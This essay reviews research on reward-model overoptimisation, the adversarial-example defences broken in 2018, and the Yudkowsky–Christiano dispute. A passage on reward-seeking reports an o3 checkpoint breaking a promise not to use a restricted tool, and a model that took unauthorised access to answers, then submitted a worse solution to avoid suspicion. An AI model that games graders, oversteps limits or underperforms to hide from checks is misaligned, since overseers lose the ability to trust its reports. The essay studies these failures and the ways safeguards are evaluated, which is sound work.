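With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives a true reward of *d*(1 − 0.1*d*), which rises to 2.5 at *d* = 5 and falls back to zero at *d* = 10. If the small reward model's score simply equalled *d*, it would be 10 at that point, even though the answers would be no better than the ones the language model started with. Reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion answers per question, while the largest run in the experiment used 60,000 and reached a *d* of about 3.2. That run was a real test of the first formula, because the team had chosen the formula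 using only data up to *n* = 1,000.

Random errors in the reward model could not alone explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. Answers that score 4 points above the mean are then really 2 points better on average, and those that score 8 points above it are 4 points better. Half the apparent gain is false, but more searching does not make the answers worse on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the search reaching answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

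This supports a weaker premise than Goodfellow's. The search reached answers that the scorer overrated, even though nobody was trying to fool it. But it first found answers that were actually better, whereas adding adversarial noise to a panda photograph never improves the photograph. The scorer becomes increasingly like a classifier under attack only as the search continues.

Two other results fit the narrow reading better. Larger reward models resisted optimisation better, with β shrinking smoothly as they grew, though only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their size. Using a larger language model as the optimiser also made little difference. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. That comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warned that their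 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that their formulas might not hold for models that could. The experiment also left out the error that arises because real human judgments may not match what people actually want.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) obtained better results without new human labels. As the language model's answers change during training, their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current answers. The improvement suggests that at least part of the problem is ordinary distribution shift, which standard methods can reduce.

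### Correcting the scorer with fresh feedback

The most practical reply to Goodfellow is that developers can collect human judgments on the system's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them before optimising further. The reward model then needs to be accurate only near the system's current behaviour, not on every input that an unlimited search could find. On this view, poor robustness mostly means that training needs more human labels. It doesn't necessarily make the final system unsafe, because the reward model is only a tool for training that system.

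Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this approach. If *k* rounds of reinforcement learning each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, with a new reward model every time, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round loses all its gain by the time *d* reaches about 7.4. Four rounds covering the same total distance would end with a gain of about 5.1. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became short enough.

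Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried it with four rounds, again using a large reward model in place of people. The reward models became harder to exploit from round to round, especially when each new one trained on all the comparisons collected so far. For most versions of the method, the gains faded after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version. The language model had 410 million parameters and the reward models had at most 160 million, which is small by current standards, so the number of useful rounds may differ in larger systems.

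The cost of labels matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' kind of experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL the search may use. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The reason is similar to why the tallest of a million people is not much taller than the tallest of a thousand. However, all the comparisons were between answers from the original model, so the result shows how slowly a larger fixed collection helps and does not measure the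 value of fresh feedback.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* accepts that fresh feedback reduces the problem but gives two ways it could fail. The system might exploit the reward model faster than people can supply corrections. This is more likely when training has to teach a new skill, which takes many more steps than bringing out something the model can already do. The system might also learn to fool the people giving feedback. Even a perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would accurately predict their mistaken judgments.

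Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, but they don't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers.

### Avoiding the search for high grades

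A more radical reply is that graders will always have exploitable errors, so nobody should build an agent whose aim is a high grade. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, one agent wants to make screwdrivers, and another wants to make whatever its screwdriver classifier rates highest. They may behave alike while they can think of only a few designs, but the more designs the second agent considers, the more likely it is to choose one that the classifier badly overrates. The first has no reason to look for such a design, even if its own idea of a screwdriver is imperfect. If this is right, Goodfellow's second premise describes an avoidable mistake in building agents, and developers who avoid it would not need a perfectly robust grader.

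Under this reply, developers can still use a grader in training, provided the trained agent doesn't end up pursuing the grade. But training is also a search for high scores, and developers don't directly choose which goals the agent learns.

FAR.AI's comparison of alignment methods separates the incentive to exploit a helper model from the ability to do so. Its ratings are subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
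|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification, in which copies of an imitating model answer one another's questions | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools that test or inspect a finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

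The two riskiest methods use the helper's judgment as the training signal, so a system can earn reward by fooling the helper. Fresh feedback doesn't remove that incentive, although it gives the system less time to benefit from any one mistake. Imitation largely removes the incentive, but an imitator reaches only about human performance. Auditing tools have some exposure because developers may use the results to decide which training runs to keep, which favours systems that happen to pass.

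FAR.AI was more hopeful about alignment methods that work despite vulnerable helper systems than about making those systems robust. Its priority differs from Goodfellow's, although both arguments start from the same weakness.

### Models that act on beliefs about their graders

Researchers can now partly test whether training produces systems that pursue the grade. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect this when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model then behaves the same way as one that aims to do what the developers want.

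The researchers separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader favours one way of writing a loop in Python and users or developers favour another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The difference in how often the copies use the first style shows whose preference they follow. The researchers used training rather than a prompt, which would have been simpler, because models sometimes recognise a prompt that states such preferences as a test.

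Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend varied between evaluations. In a separate test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. It did so 9% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader prefers honesty and the leadership rewards finishing the task. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so the main effect of the documents was to make it much more honest when they said the grader valued honesty.

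Deliberately training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the cheating one. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), notes that this matched Redwood's impression that the model had learned to cheat only weakly.

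These experiments and Gao and colleagues' curves concern different parts of Goodfellow's argument. Goodfellow's maximiser could exploit a scorer's errors without representing the scorer at all, whereas some of these models reasoned explicitly about who was checking their work. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That is much closer to the deliberate manipulation that Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to attempt. More training may not remove the tendency, since a model that correctly predicts its grader earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intend. However, the experiments do not show that the grader was a fragile neural network or that the models had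 found inputs that fooled one, and a reward-seeking model with an accurate grader may behave well.

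## The defences broken in 2018 and what they taught about testing safety measures

In December 2017, Goodfellow presented thermometer encoding as progress against adversarial examples. Two months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that it gave no measurable protection on its own. They re-tested nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their methods resisted an attacker who knows everything about the model. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient, which stops common attacks from finding a model's errors but does not remove the errors. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and the re-tests supported their published figures.

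### How a hidden gradient looks like robustness

Suppose a classifier's input is a single number between 0 and 1 instead of a picture. An input of 0.50 is an aeroplane, and the classifier labels it correctly, but it wrongly labels everything from 0.53 to 0.56 "cat". The attacker may move the input by up to 0.05, which is enough to reach the error. If the classifier reports probabilities, "cat" might get 1% at 0.50, 6% at 0.51, 25% at 0.52 and 60% at 0.53. Because the probability rises with the input, an attacker who follows the slope reaches the error in three steps of 0.01.

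Now suppose the designer makes the classifier report only its most likely label. The graph for "cat" becomes a flat line at zero that jumps to one at 0.53. At 0.50 the gradient is zero, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow and stays there. The tester counts this input as correctly classified under attack, yet the classifier still labels 0.53 "cat".

OpenAI's 2017 post used much the same thought experiment and described a way round the problem. The attacker trains a second, smooth model to imitate the first, uses the copy's gradient to find adversarial examples, and relies on those examples also fooling the original.

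Athalye and colleagues found that defences hid the gradient in three ways, and they showed how to attack each kind. Some defences contained jumps like the one above, or other operations with no usable slope. The attack runs the real classifier but substitutes a similar smooth function when it calculates the gradient. Other defences altered the picture or the network at random, so the gradient changed from one run to the next. The attack averages the gradient over many runs, using expectation over transformation, the method behind the printed turtle. A third group passed the picture through a long chain of calculations. The gradient of a chain is a product of many slopes, and fifty slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to use. The attack can approximate the whole chain with a simpler function, or search over a different variable that avoids it.

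The table gives the robust accuracy that designers had published for six of the methods and the robust accuracy measured in the re-test. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is much harder than CIFAR-10, so figures for the two are not comparable.

| Method | Test pictures | Claimed | After re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
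| Transforming the picture before classifying it | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the picture at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the picture with a more natural one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| A variant of adversarial training, at half the usual budget | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The designers of the random resizing method had considered an attack that averaged over many more of its random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used such an attack to reduce the accuracy to zero.

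Of the three methods not in the table, one switched off parts of the network at random. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack, and its accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. A method for detecting adversarial examples kept 5% accuracy. Defense-GAN, the one they broke only partly, kept 55% on handwritten digits. It replaces each digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. They found adversarial digits that the generator could produce. A perfect version of the defence would have passed these on unchanged, so the real version protected some digits only because its copies were inexact.

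### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding grew out of Goodfellow's linear account of adversarial examples. On that account, small changes add up because a network responds almost linearly to each pixel, so making the response jump might stop them from adding up. *Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues including Goodfellow, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds. Raising that pixel by the usual budget of 8/255, to about 0.69, leaves the code unchanged, but raising a pixel from 0.69 to 0.72 switches the seventh digit to a one.

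Combined with adversarial training, the encoding appeared to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%. Buckman and colleagues designed their own attack for the encoded values because the jumps have no slope, and they used it for both training and testing.

The defenders' results already showed that their direct attack was too weak. Pictures altered to fool a different model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, whereas the direct attack left it at 80%. An attacker who can see inside a model can do anything an outsider can, so a direct attack that does worse must be missing pictures the model would get wrong.

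Athalye and colleagues kept the jumps when running the classifier but replaced each one with a ramp when calculating the gradient. For threshold *k* out of *l*, the ramp is

$$\min\big(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

which is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it. These gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they lead to errors. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at half the usual budget and to 0% at the full budget, no better than an ordinary network.

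With adversarial training, accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training reaches without the encoding. The model had trained against an attack that missed many of its errors, so it never learned to correct them. The encoding therefore made the model easier to fool, even though the published score rose by almost 30 points. A change of architecture that removed adversarial examples would have been good evidence that the problem was only fragile machine vision, and for a few months the encoding seemed to remove many of them.

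### Ten detectors and thirteen more defences

The failures in 2018 were part of a pattern. A year earlier, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had examined ten methods for detecting and rejecting adversarial examples, a task that seems easier than classifying them correctly. Against an attacker who knew about the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

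One detector was a second network trained to tell altered digits from ordinary ones, and it caught 98% of adversarial digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class beside the ten digits and searched for changes that would get an image classified as a wrong digit rather than as adversarial. The search succeeded every time, and the changes were only slightly larger than before (2.31 against 2.05 by their distance measure).

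The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network and checked whether the answer varied. The first attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for it failed, because the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. They worked out why and designed changes that fooled many random versions of the network at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network, but people still could not see them. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attack, they would have reported that the defence was fairly good.

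According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and broke every one. Most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence. The researchers had picked the thirteen to cover a variety of ideas rather than at random, and they reported every result. They contacted all the designers. One team did not reply, and the others agreed that the attacks worked.

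Breaking the thirteen defences took no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defences with an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others had measured the attack's progress by a number that could improve without bringing the attack closer to a wrong label. One defence used a discontinuous function to deprive attackers of a gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had shown how to get around such functions. Several of the defences that included adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, as thermometer encoding had.

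### Why adversarial training held up better

Adversarial training is meant to correct the errors that an attack finds, but a model can also lower its training loss by making the attack fail, which is easy when the attack is weak. OpenAI described this happening in early versions of the method. The trained models often resisted a direct attack but failed on adversarial pictures made to fool another model, which suggested that training had flattened the gradient more than it had corrected errors.

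Mądry and colleagues trained against a multi-step attack instead, and checked whether it was finding the most damaging changes. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. If much more damaging changes existed, methods that follow the gradient were unlikely to find them. The team conjectured that a model able to resist this attack would resist any other attack based on gradients, and invited outsiders to attack their published networks.

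The conjecture has not failed as the other defences did, but adversarial training gives only partial protection. The CIFAR-10 network is 47% accurate under attack, so it still gets more than half the pictures wrong, though later versions of the method did better. Adversarial training kept its published score partly because that score was modest and had been measured against a strong attack.

### Rules for testing a defence

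After these failures, researchers settled on stricter tests, many of which Carlini and colleagues had collected in 2019. The most important is the adaptive attack, in which the tester designs an attack for the new defence instead of relying only on attacks built for older ones. The tester assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may still depend on a secret, such as a random number, if its owner can replace the secret easily and an attacker cannot work it out from the model's answers.

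Other checks reveal a hidden gradient. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of one:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's parameters does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more errors.

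A properly working attack should produce none of these results. For instance, an attacker with no limit on changes could turn every picture the same plain grey, and any classifier could then only guess. However, a defence can pass all five checks and still be weak.

Publishing a defence's code and trained model lets other researchers find mistakes that its designers cannot see. The designers of seven of the ten detection methods had not released their code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. By 2020, the code for all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was public or available on request.

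Standard benchmarks also guard against the incomparable scores that result when designers choose and tune their own tests. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the most widely used is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020) and that came to hold more than 120 evaluations. It applies AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no adjustment, one of which does not use gradients. A model gets credit for a picture only if all four attacks fail on it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, illustrates the reason with two attacks that each defeat a different half of the pictures. Testing with either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

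RobustBench can automate its tests only because it limits which models it accepts. It excludes models whose gradient is zero, models that behave randomly and models that run their own search before answering, since standard attacks often fail on these for reasons unrelated to robustness. Even for the models it accepts, Croce and colleagues ask outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

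### A 2024 defence that imitated human vision

Even a well-known benchmark attack can give a misleading measure of how robust a new kind of defence is. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) treated adversarial examples as a small version of the alignment problem. In their view, training tries to convey a judgment that people hold but cannot write down, and adversarial examples show where the machine's version differs from the human one. They tried to bring the two closer together, hoping that robustness would follow.

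Their model receives each picture at several resolutions at once, with added noise and jitter, loosely imitating how eyes move. It also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. When a photograph of a dog is altered so that the final layer classifies it as a car, the earlier layers often still classify it as a dog. CrossMax, a rule inspired by a type of auction, combines the predictions so that no single overconfident one determines the result.

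Without any adversarial training, the model reached about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the wrong class, rather than apparent noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial changes make sense to people will also be robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the model from its published code. Their copies scored 62% and 48% under AutoAttack, as they expected from the code's documentation. They then checked the test by rebuilding the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time. The model also gave different answers on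 different runs, a property that RobustBench excludes.

CrossMax was hiding the gradient. The researchers replaced it with a simple average, attacked that version and tested the altered pictures on the real model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33%, compared with 54% under a longer standard attack. Averaging over the model's randomness and running the new attack for longer cut accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The researchers tested only 100 pictures, so these figures are uncertain by a few points, but the fall in accuracy is much larger than that.

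Some of the successful changes did resemble the wrong class, so the model had the human-like property its designers had hoped for but was still easy to fool. For anyone who takes vision as a small model of alignment, this is a reason to be wary of judging a system by reassuring signs. The first version of the re-test was also wrong. Fort found a bug that had let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered pictures and check them with a separate program, so that an error in the attack cannot go unnoticed in the scoring.

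### From image classifiers to other safety measures

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini presented his own field to alignment researchers as "a cautionary tale". He demonstrated an attack on a defence published at a top security conference. The defended model classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, but its designers' attack, which should have lowered accuracy, raised it to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

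Carlini argued that researchers had made such mistakes on the problem that is easiest to test. Everyone agrees on what counts as an error by an image classifier, and researchers can search for errors with the same calculation that trains the classifier. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but he doubted that anyone could do this for a language model. His field had made little progress after more than 9,000 papers, and he advised alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. For similar reasons, FAR.AI prefers alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable helper models.

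Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why language models are harder to evaluate. There is no formula for deciding whether an answer is harmful, so researchers often ask another language model to judge, and that model can also be wrong or vulnerable to attack. Text changes in whole words or pieces of words, which makes gradients much less useful, and people still found better attacks than automated searches did. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a tester may be unable to reproduce an earlier result. Rando and colleagues report that later work has already found some language-model defences weaker than their original evaluations suggested.

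Carlini's point about evidence carries over best to other safety measures. When testers report that a measure works because they could not make it fail, the result is only as reliable as their search was thorough. This is as true of a chatbot filter as of a classifier of small photographs, and it does not depend on gradients. It is less clear that other safety measures will fail as often as image defences did.

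Deployed systems have protections that the image research deliberately ruled out. Their owners can keep the parameters secret, watch for suspicious use and limit how many queries each user sends. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks without access to the parameters can need more than 100,000 queries. At a limit of 1,000 a day, one account would need over three months to send them, and someone might notice. In the 2018 lecture *Machine Learning*, Mądry also described the number of queries as an obstacle, though one that better methods were reducing. An attack that transfers from another model may need very few queries, so a rate limit does little against it.

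Rando and colleagues accept that secrecy and layers of protection have clearly helped to keep harmful content from users. But they object that the same measures prevent outsiders from testing the system properly, so nobody learns how much of the apparent safety is real. There is also evidence that layers add less protection than one might expect. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than the individual defences did. In that case, however, an attacker could search for one change that defeated all the defences together. That is harder when the layers include human review or account suspensions, so the result is better evidence about stacking similar filters than about layered security in general.

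The other reason is that image defences were unusually easy to attack. The attacker knows every parameter, can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts and wins by causing any wrong label. Carlini conceded that this problem may have been too hard. A chatbot's designers may have a simpler task in one respect, because a chatbot can refuse to give bomb instructions in every context, whereas a classifier must still recognise guacamole while never mistaking a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can break a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

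Carlini said that text might be easier to defend than images, because there are far fewer possible inputs, but that he would have no way of knowing whether a defence had succeeded. Three researchers were able to find the faults in the ICLR defences within months because image classifiers are easy to attack. Similar faults in a safeguard that is harder to attack could go unnoticed for much longer.

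## Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2018 disagreement over whether more computing power would help

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had already proposed the kind of plan that Carlini advised against, one that depended on solving something close to adversarial examples. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) summarised the plan in July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in the comments that he and Christiano probably disagreed on two critical points, one of which was whether training can remove the kind of error that adversarial examples expose. Their exchange is probably the most explicit use of adversarial examples in a dispute about catastrophic risk from AI.

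### Training an assistant with copies of a weaker one

Christiano's plan starts with a weak AI assistant that people trust. Many copies of it work together, splitting hard questions into easier ones, so the group can do more than any single copy. The group then trains a new assistant by giving it examples to imitate, rating its actions and occasionally examining its reasoning in depth. Copies of the new assistant form the next group, and the cycle repeats. Each new assistant is weaker than the group that trains it, so the group should be able to recognise if the assistant is planning something harmful.

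Zhu, whose summary Christiano endorsed as reasonable, accepted that such an assistant would get many details of human values wrong, but it would only have to avoid trying to cause a catastrophe. Zhu listed worst-case guarantees among the plan's open problems and noted that they would require models to withstand adversarial inputs, which nobody in machine learning knew how to ensure.

Yudkowsky (2018) had raised this weakness in March, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He granted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as trustworthy as the person, but argued that the safety of an inexact one depends on how it differs. In his view, an assistant exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would be nearly as safe, while one whose outputs were only numerically close to Christiano's would quickly lose the safety guarantee "against smart adversarial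 perturbations". Christiano answered that he did not expect perfect imitation either. He hoped that a stronger overseer could detect harmful side effects and search for situations in which an assistant would behave badly.

### Yudkowsky's squiggles

Gradient descent, the usual training method, produces a function that agrees with people's labels on nearly all the data. Yudkowsky expected the function to also contain "weird squiggles", places where it departs from what people meant even though the inputs look typical of the training data. Adversarial examples reveal such places in image classifiers.

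Yudkowsky was concerned with systems that search hard for ways to achieve a goal. Any action that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random action, so the search takes the system to unusual inputs, where it can reach squiggles that a system meeting only ordinary inputs might never reach. Goodfellow had made a similar argument about learned rewards, and Yudkowsky applied it to any learned component of a powerful AI system. He thought Christiano kept assuming that training for a behaviour yields that behaviour, when it yields something that mostly conforms but has squiggles.

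Yudkowsky thought more computing power would not help, at least not "in bounded in-universe amounts". He predicted that when people began trying to build general AI with machine learning, Goodfellow would not yet have a competitive training method free of squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He also said he would recommend giving Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively. The prediction is hard to refute, because a robust method would not count against it if the method were too slow or inaccurate to compete, or if it resisted human attackers but not a more intelligent one.

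Yudkowsky also compared Christiano's plan to generative adversarial networks, Goodfellow's method of training an image generator against a second network that learns to detect its fakes. In a world where the plan could work, he wrote, these networks would have become stable within six months of their invention. Christiano replied that, by Goodfellow's account, they had worked on the night Goodfellow thought of them, and that they were unstable in about the ways one would expect from theory. He added that he would be satisfied if alignment went equally well.

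### Christiano's prediction about capacity and data

Christiano said he did not really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. He argued that developers can keep retraining a system on any strange inputs it generates, which works if a few errors along the way do no lasting harm.

Christiano predicted that a network would probably need to be larger, and to train on more data, to classify every slightly altered picture correctly than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

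Even in a very simple problem, a model that gets nearly every case right can be far from getting every case right. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gilmer and others in which two classes of points lie on the surfaces of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary between the classes was a stretched sphere that, along most of its axes, lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so it would misclassify some points even though random sampling had found none. A person would need far fewer than a million points to notice that they all lie at one of two distances from the centre. The boundary is a good example of a squiggle, but the experiment also fits Christiano's view that getting everything right takes more resources than getting nearly everything right.

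Christiano did not say how much more computing power would be needed. Earlier that year he had considered a case in which finding the *N*th failure of a model takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much computing power would find only ten more. The world is far more varied than any training procedure, so it would eventually produce some of the failures the search had missed. He proposed making the search easier, for example by letting the adversary look inside the model or asking it to find anything suspicious instead of an actual catastrophe.

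### A wide margin around catastrophe

Christiano also argued that safety does not require an exact copy of the intended function. He defined a catastrophic failure as one that nobody could recover from, even if it happened in a laboratory. He thought a system could leave "an extremely wide safety margin" around acts that would cause such a failure and still do its job.

Suppose a model estimates how dangerous each action is on a scale from 0 to 1, its estimates are never wrong by more than 0.3, and every catastrophic action has a true danger of at least 0.9. If the system refuses any action with an estimate above 0.5, it refuses every catastrophic action even if all its estimates are slightly wrong, because catastrophic actions get estimates of at least 0.6. It still allows every action with a true danger below 0.2.

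The weak point is the requirement that a model never fail catastrophically. An attack can move an image classifier's probability for the correct label from nearly one to nearly zero, and no margin is wide enough for an error of that size. Training would therefore have to limit the worst error as well as the average one. Christiano hoped this was feasible because avoiding catastrophe is easier than matching human judgment in detail, so many different models would manage it. He assumed that leaving a margin makes the main task only slightly harder, and that training can tell a model with a wide margin from one that would fail in some rare case.

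Another commenter doubted that catastrophes could be separated from the rest of an ambitious task, such as helping to prevent a nuclear war. If a system makes thousands of small decisions, a vote among several copies can correct independent mistakes but not shared ones. Even separately trained models can share mistakes, since adversarial examples can transfer between image classifiers. Christiano replied that the margin was meant to stop individual decisions from mattering too much, but that it could not always do so.

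### What the odds refer to

Christiano estimated a chance of more than 1/3 that alignment is among the tasks that "scale well", and believed Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it isn't. His example of scaling well was cryptography. Once programmers have written a good encryption library, they can keep up with faster computers by choosing larger security parameters, such as longer keys, without redesigning anything. Alignment would scale well if developers could similarly apply the same methods to more powerful AI systems without much new work each time.

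These odds do not measure whether adversarial training will make image classifiers robust, or whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The gap is also smaller than it may sound, because someone who puts the chance at 40% agrees with Christiano but still expects alignment to need continual extra work. Christiano said he took that possibility seriously and that even complete agreement on this question would not settle his larger disagreements with Yudkowsky's institute.

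### Which parts image classifiers can test

Several teams have since tested the prediction about capacity and data directly, by varying the size of a network and its training set and measuring robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues had already found that resisting attacks took a larger network. But Christiano did not say how much computing power would be needed, and Yudkowsky was talking about amounts that someone could use. Both were right if robustness improves with scale but full robustness would take more computing power than anyone could ever use.

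Image experiments provide much less evidence about inputs that a system finds through its own search. Goodfellow had pointed out that these inputs need not stay close to an existing photograph.

A wrong label also does no lasting damage, because researchers can record it and retrain the classifier. Christiano thought the harder problem was a model whose mistake is to disable the process meant to correct it. He had earlier distinguished malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do harm, from benign ones, and was mainly interested in the malign kind. An image classifier's errors are all benign in this sense.

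### Redwood Research's injury filter

In 2022, Redwood Research tried adversarial training on language, in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, by Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, describes a system meant to continue stories without injuring any characters. Injury stood in for catastrophe because people can recognise it easily and small models can learn to detect it. AXRP's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) divides alignment into overseeing difficult work and preventing catastrophes, and places the project within that division.

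A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and proposes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces or worsens an injury. If the estimate is too high, the language model proposes another sentence. The classifier had 304 million parameters and started with 166,210 labelled extracts.

The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 passages intended to get an injury past it. GPT-3, a large language model, then paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more. For the last 4,904, the contractors used software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The highlighting relied on gradients, as attacks on images do, but there was no limit on how much the contractors could change a passage. Ziegler and colleagues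 wanted to expose every weakness because, as they explained in an earlier version of the paper, a powerful misaligned system might deliberately try to get around its filters. The same version gives the estimates in the table's last row.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
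| Injuries missed in ordinary extracts, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
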